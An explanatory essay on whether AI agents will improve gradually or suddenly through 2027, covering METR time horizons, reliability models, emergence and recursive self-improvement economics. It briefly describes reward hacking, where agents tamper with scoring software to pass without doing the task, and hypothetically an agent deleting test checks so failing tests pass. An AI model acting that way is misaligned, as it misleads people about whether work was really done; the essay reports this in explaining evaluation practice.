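# Will AI agents improve gradually or suddenly over the next year?

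## What counts as gradual or sudden progress

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, such as files, a terminal or a web browser, to pursue a goal over many steps. Shivam writes in *AI in 2026*, a newspaper review of the year, that a chatbot can explain how to book a flight, whereas an agent searches for flights, compares them, fills in the passenger's details and, once the passenger approves, completes the booking. During 2026, agents spread from coding tools into phones and office software. Forecasters now disagree about the twelve months to December 2027. Some expect agents to improve steadily, while others expect them to become able quite suddenly to work on their own, perhaps even on building the next generation of AI.

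Much of this disagreement is about what "gradual" and "sudden" mean. For example, Shivam predicts that in 2027 agents will probably handle longer tasks with less human intervention, which would be true whether progress was gradual or sudden.

### One task, step by step

There is no agreed definition of an agent, as Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) points out, but agents all run much the same loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the one inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, called the harness, sends the model a prompt. If the model outputs a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a final message to the user with no tool call.

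Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a small example of this loop in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code. A programmer asks it to fix the failing tests for a file called auth.ts. Without further input from the programmer, the model runs the tests and gets three failures, reads the file and its tests, edits the file, and runs the tests again. All three now pass, and the model reports the fix in one line.

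Autonomy is how much of a task an agent completes correctly without human help, so in this case the agent was fully autonomous. Making the tests pass by deleting the checks inside them would not have counted, even if the agent had done it alone, because the programmer's file would still have been broken.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines autonomy differently, as the extent to which developers design an agent to act without its user. It sorts agents into five levels by the user's role, from operator to observer. By that definition, a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must ask before every action, and a company could raise its agents' autonomy overnight by changing a default setting, with no technical progress. A forecast about what agents can do should not come true because of such a change.

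### The time horizon

The measure at the centre of the dispute comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks in software and research and timed skilled professionals on most of them. One of the easy ones, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes a person three seconds. One of the hard ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours. They then ran AI agents on the same tasks, about eight times each, and fitted a curve to the results:

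probability of success = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a skilled person, and β sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is 50%, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. The 80% time horizon is the length at which that chance is 80%.

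Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the factor is five, a hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of 24 minutes. A logistic curve through those two points gives it a success rate of roughly 65% on one-hour tasks and 20% on ten-hour tasks. It is therefore accurate to call it either a two-hour agent or a 24-minute agent, depending on the success rate used.

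METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can run by itself. Agents usually finish the tasks they get right several times faster than people do. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

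The human times also come from people who are new to the task, like new contractors. When Kwa and colleagues tested some of METR's own coding issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A task that takes a contractor two hours may therefore take a maintainer only 7 to 24 minutes. This difference matters when comparing METR's figures with figures from inside a company.

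### A jump, an acceleration and an on-trend year

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) repeats that figure and adds that the pace may have quickened to every four months in 2024. If the doubling time is d months, a year multiplies the horizon by 2^(12/d):

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | A two-hour horizon becomes |
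|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2-fold | 4 hours |
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 6.6 hours |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 16 hours |
| 3 months | 16-fold | 32 hours |

Every row is compatible with an on-trend year, in which a measure keeps growing at its recent rate, even if that rate is exponential. Someone who forecasts eight-fold growth may well argue that progress will be "gradual".

Progress can stay on trend for a year and still transform some people's work. Kwa and colleagues estimate that the shortest tasks that could stand alone as economically relevant projects take around one hour, and that valuable software projects take eight. If the length of the tasks an agent can complete doubles steadily every four months, it grows from one hour to eight in exactly a year. People whose work consists of tasks between those lengths would reasonably call that progress sudden.

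An acceleration is a lasting rise in the rate of progress. If the doubling time shortens from seven months to four, the horizon after a year is about 2.4 times as long as it would have been on the old trend. A change of this size is hard to detect. METR (2026) puts the historical error on a single model's horizon at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, but one impressive release is not enough to establish whether the rate has changed.

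A jump is a single step far above trend, after which the old pace may resume from a higher starting point. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of cases from the history of technology, has examples of both jumps and accelerations. Book production in Western Europe accelerated shortly after the invention of the printing press, from doubling every 104 years to doubling every 43. The flight of the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft in 1956 was both a jump and the start of an acceleration. It put the airspeed record 19 years ahead of its trend, and the record then rose by 129 miles per hour a year, up from 16, though nobody could have known on the day of the flight that this acceleration would follow.

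The scenario that worries people most, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems, appears to be an acceleration. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* points out that such a feedback loop is not strictly a discontinuity, because each step is only a little faster than the last. But if the growth rate rose far enough and soon enough, people living through it would hardly notice the difference between the two.

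Whether progress counts as gradual or sudden depends on which trend a forecaster starts from. An eight-fold increase in a year is an acceleration relative to the seven-month doubling time but in line with the four-month one, so two forecasters who agree on every number for 2027 can still disagree about whether anything unusual happened.

### How large is a jump?

AI Impacts measured the size of a jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. At the previous rate, the 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years.

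For a quantity that doubles, the same calculation can be done in doublings. Imagine that the best agent in January has a two-hour horizon and that horizons have been doubling every six months, so the trend would reach four hours in July. Instead, a new agent reaches 32 hours in July. Going from 2 to 32 hours takes four doublings, or 24 months at the old rate. It took six months, so the jump is 18 months. If the new agent had reached only five hours, the jump would have been about two months, well inside the measurement error.

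AI Impacts only recorded jumps equal to ten or more years of progress. That threshold suits bridges and cathedrals but is too high to be useful for agents, whose jumps are better measured in months of progress. If the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles every six months, ten years of progress is twenty doublings, or about a million-fold increase. An agent that can complete two-hour tasks would have to jump to projects that take about a thousand working years.

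The size of a jump also depends on the curve used to represent earlier progress. The steamship Great Eastern was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. AI Impacts put the same ship 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, in which the growth rate keeps rising. A forecaster who expects a jump should first choose the trend line to measure it against.

### Log-odds and the Epoch Capabilities Index

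Percentages cause a separate confusion. When an agent's success rate on some benchmark goes from 2% to 4%, that looks like nothing, and a rise from 10% to 18% looks like real progress. In log-odds, the logarithm of successes divided by failures, they are about the same size:

| Change in success rate | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | −3.89 | −3.18 | 0.71 |
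| 10% to 18% | −2.20 | −1.52 | 0.68 |
| 96% to 98% | 3.18 | 3.89 | 0.71 |

Each of these changes roughly doubles the odds of success. The log-odds scale is preferable because the expression inside σ in METR's curve is exactly the log-odds. If β stays constant, every doubling of the horizon adds the same amount to the log-odds on any given task, while the percentage rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

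The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same function. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score per model, using the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a benchmark is σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's ECI, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. The units are arbitrary. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the scale puts the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between models are meaningful. A model with a given ECI can score very differently on different benchmarks. Epoch AI lists GPT-5 mini, on its medium setting, at about 142, with 78% on a mock mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems.

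A worked example from Epoch AI shows why a single benchmark is a poor measure of how sudden progress is. Two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score on WeirdML goes from 39% to 59%. On ARC-AGI it goes from 25% to 72%, so the same improvement looks much more sudden.

Around the ECI's launch, five ECI points corresponded very roughly to one doubling of METR's horizon. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML. If horizons double steadily every four months, ARC-AGI goes from mostly failed to mostly solved in about ten months, while WeirdML takes more than two years. So solving a benchmark within a year is decent evidence that models have reached its level, but weak evidence that progress has sped up. A bend in the combined index would be better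 evidence of a speedup, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* proposes looking for one as one use of the index.

### Test scores, real work and the economy

A forecast about agents can concern their capability in a test, their reliability in real work or their effect on the economy, and it can be right about one and wrong about another.

METR warns against treating an agent's 50% horizon as the length of task one can hand over to it. Some work, especially work that is hard to check, needs a success rate of 98% or more before automating it is worthwhile. If the hypothetical agent from earlier had an eight-hour horizon and a curve of the same shape, it would reach 98% only on tasks of about five minutes. This figure is only an illustration, because it extends the curve further than METR's data can support. METR also doubts that doubling the horizon doubles the amount of automation. An agent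 that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take longer to fix.

How capable agents appear also depends on the kind of task. METR's tasks are self-contained, and software can score them against clear criteria. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar pace on both. METR found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks.

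Agents' economic effects depend on whether people decide to use them, as well as on reliability. Anthropic concluded from its usage data that people give agents less autonomy than the models can handle. A year of fast progress may therefore have little effect on the economy, while large changes could come in a year with no progress at all, as firms catch up with agents they already have. For example, the forecast that by December 2027 agents will do a day's programming unaided could come true on METR's tasks but fail in most companies, with programmers' employment unchanged.

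The two camps tend to look at different parts of this picture. The technologist Ramez Naam, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy expect slower or bounded gains. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, consider rapid acceleration likely or already under way. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues mainly from the short length of the tasks that agents finish reliably inside AI companies. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues mainly from how fast capabilities have been rising at Anthropic. Their figures could both be right, since Naam's concern reliability and Cotra's concern the rate of capability growth. They would still disagree about the coming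 year, because Cotra thinks the speed-up could compound and Naam thinks agents in real, messy work are improving far more slowly than one would predict from the charts.

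## Theoretical reasons to expect a smooth year or a sudden one

Cotra and Naam disagree partly about mechanisms. A long task gives an agent many chances to fail, so depending on how errors add up, a small gain in accuracy can let it finish much longer tasks. Whether a speed-up in AI research compounds depends on how much of the research agents can do and how quickly the remaining problems get harder. Theory cannot settle either question for the year to December 2027, but it does show which assumptions a forecast depends on.

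### Small errors over many steps

Imagine a task made up of n steps, each of which the agent gets right with probability p. If one failed step ruins the task, and the steps fail independently of one another, the agent finishes with probability pⁿ. The longest chain it finishes half the time is then

n = ln 0.5 / ln p ≈ 0.69 / (1 − p)

| Success per step | Steps finished half the time | Steps finished 80% of the time |
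|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |

Raising the success rate per step, p, from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point but makes the chain of steps an agent can complete ten times longer, because the chain doubles in length each time the failure rate, 1 − p, halves. Time horizons will therefore grow exponentially if developers keep cutting the failure rate by the same proportion in each period. An eight-fold longer horizon in a year needs an eight-fold lower failure rate.

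The arithmetic doesn't show how hard those cuts are. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described the difficulty as a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said that a demo that works 90% of the time is the first nine, and that each further nine (99%, 99.9% and so on) takes about as much work as the one before. He had a nearly perfect ride in a Waymo car around 2014, but thought in 2025 that self-driving was still far from finished. By his rough count, Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there.

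Karpathy's argument is compatible with exponential growth. Each nine cuts failures tenfold and so makes the chain ten times longer. If a team does the same amount of work every year, the nines arrive at regular intervals and the horizon grows exponentially. Two or three nines in five years correspond to a doubling time of six to nine months, a range that includes the seven months Kwa and colleagues found for agents. This match is weak evidence, since Karpathy was guessing at the number of nines and driving is not programming. His argument does count against several nines arriving at once. It also explains how he could use coding agents daily and still expect them to need about a decade before they could stand in for an employee or an intern.

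Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has used the same arithmetic in lectures since 2023 to reach a much bleaker conclusion, that language models can never be made reliable because they write answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. LeCun argues that AI therefore needs a different design, one that plans with an internal model of the world.

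The weak point is the assumption that mistakes are final. An agent can recover from a mistake, for example by running its tests, seeing that some fail and editing the file again. If it repairs a share r of its errors, the rate of unrepaired errors per step is (1 − p)(1 − r). An agent that gets 99% of steps right and repairs nine mistakes out of ten does as well as one that gets 99.9% right and repairs none. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models adapted to mistakes markedly better than older ones, which tended to repeat actions that had not worked.

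Error recovery seems one of the more plausible sources of a jump, because it is a general skill and could improve across many kinds of task at once. A ten-fold cut in uncorrected errors is equivalent to 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at a four-month doubling time.

### The half-life model

The philosopher Toby Ord turned this reasoning into a model that METR's data can test. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) borrowed the idea of a hazard rate from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment, given survival so far. Ord proposed that an agent's hazard rate is constant for each minute that the task would take a person. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive isotope, and the 50% time horizon is its half-life:

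probability of success = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. This is a simple explanation for why an agent that can do a day's work can't just do it twice. If an agent has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The model fixes every other horizon once the 50% horizon is known. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.322, times as long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had horizons of 59 minutes and 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He also worked out how long a high-reliability horizon takes to reach the length that the 50% horizon has today. At a seven-month doubling time he put the delays at roughly one, two, four and six years. Here they are to the nearest month, with a four-month doubling time added:

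| Success rate | Horizon relative to the 50% horizon | Delay if horizons double every 7 months | Delay if horizons double every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3 | 11 months | 7 months |
| 90% | 1/7 | 19 months | 11 months |
| 99% | 1/69 | 43 months | 24 months |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 66 months | 38 months |

If this is right, then even at the faster pace, a task that agents complete half the time in December 2026 will be one they complete 90% of the time within a year, but they won't reach 99% until the end of 2028. People who can tolerate one failure in ten will therefore see a large change in 2027, before agents are reliable enough for people who need 99%.

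Claude Opus 4.5 fits the half-life model badly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR measured its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. A half-life of 4 hours 49 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times the measured one. The 50% figure is uncertain because METR had few long tasks to test with, but rounding probably doesn't explain a gap this large.

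Opus 4.5 failed more often on short tasks and succeeded more often on long ones than a constant hazard rate would predict. Its 50% horizon was the longest METR had published, but its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models. The release was therefore a jump only at the 50% success rate. A forecast of the 50% horizon alone can come true even if agents become no more reliable on half-hour tasks.

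### Why long tasks go better than the half-life model predicts

Ord dropped the constant rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted another researcher's fits of a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

probability of success = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

When k is 1, this is the half-life model, and when k is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on. Every AI model's k came out below 1, mostly around 0.6, against about 0.37 for people. So a person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. k barely changed across successive AI models over the years. Progress came almost entirely through λ, so the failure rate shrank by the same factor at every length, as we would expect if step reliability improved steadily.

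Opus 4.5 is still odd. Its two horizons alone imply a k of about 0.48, partway to the human value, but the full fit gave it a k typical of agents. Ord was puzzled by this and suspected noise.

The choice of curve is a bigger problem for anyone forecasting dependable agents. METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than a Weibull curve, and the two agree reasonably well in the middle of the reliability range. At 99% reliability, however, the Weibull horizon is a twentieth as long as the logistic one. That gap is more than four doublings, while a year of progress at a four-month doubling time is three, so the choice of curve affects a 99% forecast for December 2027 more than a year of progress does.

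A k below 1 also does not establish that agents become steadier as they work through a task, because a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. For example, suppose an agent faces equal numbers of each, with a half-life of ten hours on easy tasks and half an hour on hard ones. Its hazard rate is constant within each kind. It succeeds on 73% of half-hour tasks. A single half-life fitted to that figure predicts 4% success on five-hour tasks, but the real rate is 35%, nearly all of it from easy tasks. The hazard rate appears to fall only because the agent has already failed at most of the hard tasks. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved more generally that curves like METR's, where k or the corresponding slope is 1 or less, are compatible with hazard rates that fall, stay constant or even rise within each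 task.

Zhao avoids the problem by looking at repeated runs. With a constant hazard rate, completing a task four times in a row is exactly as hard as completing one task four times as long, however much tasks differ from one another. The horizon for four successes should therefore be four times shorter than the ordinary one, but a separate analysis that Zhao cites found it only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. Agents are therefore more consistent from run to run than a constant hazard rate would predict. This fits METR's finding that GPT-5 gave the same result every time on most tasks of about two hours.

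In Zhao's own analysis of METR's data, no AI model showed clear evidence of a hazard rate that falls over the course of a task. For five leading models in the older of two data releases, the evidence suggested a rising rate. But this result depends on assumptions that can't be checked against the data, and in the newer release it disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on. The apparent rise may only mean that the time a task takes people is a loose guide to how hard it is for an AI model.

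The better experiment varies the length of one task and keeps everything else the same. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) did this with 10,664 runs. In 28 of 36 combinations of AI model and task, a constant chance of failure per step best described how success declined as the task got longer. The other eight followed a threshold or cliff pattern, with strong models staying nearly perfect up to a critical length. The steepness of the decline depended almost as much on the kind of task as on the model.

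The forecast depends on whether agents fail because they make random errors or because they lack an ability the task requires. If the errors are random, an agent improves gradually as its error rate falls, and running it several times helps. An agent that lacks a necessary ability fails the same task every time, until a new model has that ability and passes every time. METR's repeated runs suggest that this second pattern is fairly common, so individual users may well see sudden changes on their own tasks while the average across tasks rises smoothly.

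### Smooth progress on a pass-or-fail test

Scoring can also make smooth progress look sudden. Take a 50-step task that counts as passed only if every step is right, and an agent whose failure rate per step halves every four months:

| Month | Failures per step | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 2% |
| 4 | 4% | 13% |
| 8 | 2% | 36% |
| 12 | 1% | 61% |
| 16 | 0.5% | 78% |

Nothing about the agent changed abruptly, yet within a year it went from almost always failing to usually passing.

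Researchers have already debated whether language models gain abilities gradually or suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On a test of simple arithmetic, models in the GPT-3 family scored close to zero until they reached about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and then scores rose sharply. If abilities appear without warning, forecasters cannot rely on trend lines to predict them.

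Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came mostly from the scoring. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit, so the score behaves like pⁿ, where p is the chance of getting each digit right and n is the number of digits. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, it improved smoothly. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two harsh scoring rules. By choosing a harsh enough score, they produced apparent emergence in image models, where nobody had reported any.

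In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predict text instead of by their size. On some tests, performance stayed at chance until prediction error fell below a threshold, even when they used smooth scores. Schaeffer and other colleagues found in 2024 that a multiple-choice score depends on how much probability the model gives to each wrong answer, which is hard to predict from the model's general progress.

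The mirage argument correctly explains many benchmark surprises, but it is less reassuring about real tasks, because many of them are pass-or-fail. A program that corrupts 2% of a company's customer records while moving them to a new database has failed, even though it moved the other 98% correctly. When the underlying progress is smooth, forecasters can track the failure rate and convert it into a pass rate, but this does little to help a company that sees only the pass rate.

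### The case for gradual change

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known case for gradual change. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They treat progress in AI methods, building applications, and adoption as separate processes, and argue that adoption moves only as fast as people and organisations change. Their main example is the electric motor. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large motor. The gains came after they rebuilt their factories around many small motors, which took decades.

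They also doubt that more research output means faster progress. The number of AI papers has grown exponentially, but researchers concentrate on popular ideas, so they can publish far more without finding the next important idea any sooner.

Over twelve months, the argument that adoption will be slow is strong for hospitals but weak for programmers, who can run a coding agent in a terminal they already have open without first reorganizing their workplace. The argument also doesn't limit what agents can do in a test, so Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the economy in 2027 even if the time horizons METR measures grow thirty-fold.

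Karpathy's other objection, which he made to Patel, is that agents lack the ability to remember what you tell them. The knowledge in an AI model's weights stops changing when training ends, and he compares it to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago. Text in the current session works more like short-term memory and is lost when the session ends. Developers let agents keep notes in files, which helps, but notes are a poor substitute for six months of experience in a job. Every agent is therefore in the position of the contractors in METR's comparison, who took many times as long as the staff who knew the code.

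If nobody solves this by December 2027, agents should keep improving fastest at self-contained tasks and lag in work that depends on knowing a particular company. A solution could bring abrupt change, since it would remove the same handicap from every kind of work. Karpathy said his estimate of a decade is an intuition from 15 years of watching AI predictions go wrong. He also said he had lived through two or three shifts that made the whole field look different, and that he expected more.

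In a related argument, Gary Marcus has argued since *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) that neural networks do well on problems close to their training examples and break down on problems further away. If he is right, agents will become excellent wherever companies can generate practice problems and score them automatically, and stay brittle elsewhere. This implies uneven progress more than slow progress, so agents could still improve spectacularly at programming and mathematics over the next year.

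### Bottlenecks in research

Even if agents do part of AI research very fast, the rest still takes as long as before. If agents make a share s of the work a times faster, the whole goes

1 / ((1 − s) + s/a)

times faster. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. Suppose 80% of research work goes ten times faster. A project that took 100 days now needs 20 days for the part that has not changed and 8 for the part that has, so it takes 28 days and the speed-up is about 3.6.

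| Share of work sped up | That share goes 10 times faster | That share goes 100 times faster | That share takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Gradualists usually cite the upper rows, where better agents barely help once the remaining human work dominates. The lower rows support the case for sudden improvement. With agents that work 100 times faster, raising their share of the work from 95% to 99% triples the overall speed. Bottlenecks therefore slow research for a long time, then disappear quickly if agents can take over the last few tasks.

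The formula assumes that researchers need every part of the work in fixed proportions. In practice they would adapt, for instance by running more of the experiments that had become easier to run. How far they can adapt depends on computing power, because agents that write experiments ten times faster still have to wait for chips to run them on. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure how well research labour can replace computing power at AI companies. It finds that the two can replace each other under one set of assumptions, but not under another that accounts for the growing size of experiments at the frontier. This matters a great deal because, by one estimate, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

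### When faster research feeds on itself

Agents could improve suddenly if the speed-up in the table grows over the year. Faster research produces better agents, which speed up research further. But researchers make the easy discoveries first, and each new one takes more effort, which counteracts this feedback.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out which force wins. Progress keeps accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

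- the return to research, meaning how much more efficient algorithms become for each 1% of extra research effort, once rising difficulty is taken into account;
- the extra research effort that companies get from more capable AI models;
- the extra capability that they get from more efficient algorithms.

They put the return to research at about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency (how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given capability) had both roughly tripled every year. For the last quantity, they used Epoch AI's data, in which making training 2.7 times more efficient corresponds to about 6.5 points on the ECI. The middle quantity must therefore exceed 1/6.5, which means each ECI point must bring at least 15% more research effort.

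The real figure appears to be lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration by themselves, though they seem to be getting stronger.

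Multiplying the three estimates gives a loop strength of about 0.56. Each gain leads to another 0.56 times as large, so the gains shrink until the effect dies away, and together they total about 2.3 times the original gain. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar quantity and compares it to the reproduction number of an epidemic. It also points out that progress can be fast while the number is below 1, and that the number can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration.

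The estimate is fragile in both directions. Cunningham and colleagues think the four-fold productivity gain is very likely too high, and it covers only the human part of the work. Their figure for algorithmic progress, 3-fold a year, is one of several estimates that they cite, which run from 1.5-fold to 10-fold. Recalculating the loop strength with a smaller productivity gain and with the fastest algorithmic progress gives:

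| Productivity gain over 16 ECI points | Algorithms 3 times more efficient a year | Algorithms 10 times more efficient a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4-fold | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only one of the four combinations exceeds 1, and it uses the most generous value for both inputs. Because of that one case, the published data cannot exclude a self-sustaining loop. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists called their calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

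An average over two years may also hide a recent rise. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Companies don't usually increase the computing they give to something that quickly unless it is helping, although the increase reflects the benefits they expect from agents rather than those they have already gained.

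Other parts of the economists' analysis favour a spurt followed by a slowdown. Suppose training has two equal costs and agents can reduce only one of them. A ten-fold improvement in that cost makes the whole process 1.8 times more efficient, and little is left to gain after that. Some improvements also have a ceiling. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. The robot clears the low branches very quickly, but its speed there is little evidence of how it will do higher up. A spurt of this kind would be a jump in horizons rather than an acceleration.

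The loop could also involve only narrow skills. AI models might become superb at optimising code, where a computer can check the result, without getting much better at work that nobody can check quickly. Algorithms would then improve faster, with little effect on most jobs. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than a general acceleration.

Even the models of economists who take explosive growth seriously do not produce it within a year. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulated an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors. In the simulation, growth became infinite within six years. This result assumes full automation of software research, and the two camps dispute whether agents can achieve that.

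### What each forecast needs by December 2027

If horizons keep doubling every four months, they will be eight times longer after a year, which takes 0.9 of a nine of reliability. If the doubling time fell to two months and stayed there all year, they would become 64 times longer, which takes 1.8 nines. Assuming Karpathy is right that each nine takes the same amount of work, researchers would then have to do twice as much effective work in 2027 as the current trend already includes.

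Agents could supply that extra work only if they sped up more than half of everything research involves, including the time spent waiting for experiments. If they speed up exactly half, even infinitely fast agents only double the pace, whereas at 80% they need to work only 2.7 times faster to double it. A gradualist can therefore accept that agents program well and still be right if programming is a minor part of the job, if chips are the real constraint, or if doubling the effort yields much less than double the progress. Someone who expects a sudden year has to reject all three possibilities and also think that the change will come early enough in 2027 to show up in released agents.

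A feedback loop slightly above the threshold would not produce a visible jump within a year. If a development cycle takes four months, a year has room for three more rounds after the first gain. A 10% gain then adds up to about 54% with a loop strength of 1.2, and to about 34% with a loop strength of 0.9. METR's measurement error of a factor of two would hide the difference. Feedback alone would make 2027 look sudden only if the loop were far stronger than any value in the table, and Cotra's view that the speed-up could compound depends on the loop strengthening quickly. A jump could also come without a loop, from one general advance such as agents that catch most of their own mistakes or remember what they learned last week, but none of these models can predict when that would happen.

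## What benchmark trends show

If AI were speeding up AI research, benchmark trend lines should eventually bend upwards. METR's time horizon is the longest such line for agents, starting with models from 2019. Its newest points matter most for forecasting 2027, but they are also the least certain, because the best agents of 2026 can do nearly all the tasks in the suite METR used until November.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

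METR first measures how long each task takes people by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do it as quickly as they can, with the same instructions and tools as the agents. These professionals have about five years of experience on average. The task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the human time is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks.

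Next, METR's staff connect the model to a harness and fix trivial failures on a small practice set. They run the agent six times on every task in a separate test set, with a cap on time and tokens. In some runs the agent gets a passing score without doing the task, for instance by tampering with the scoring software. METR calls this reward hacking. Software flags suspicious runs, and people review them before METR calculates anything.

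Finally, METR fits its logistic curve to the results. As a simplified example, suppose an agent passes five of six runs on half-hour tasks and two of six on eight-hour tasks. Its log-odds of success are 1.61 and −0.69. Eight hours is four doublings of half an hour, so its log-odds fall by 0.58 per doubling and reach zero, a 50% chance of success, after 2.8 doublings. Its 50% horizon is therefore about 3.5 hours, and its 80% horizon is 39 minutes.

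Suppose the agent passes one more of the eight-hour runs. Its 50% horizon more than doubles, to eight hours, while its 80% horizon rises only to 44 minutes. One run can't change METR's real estimates this much, because METR has hundreds of tasks, but any estimate based on few long tasks is sensitive in the same way. METR refits the curve many times on random resamples of the tasks and runs, and publishes the range of results to show how uncertain each estimate is.

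The doubling time comes from a second fit, a straight line through the logarithms of leading models' horizons plotted against release date.

### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

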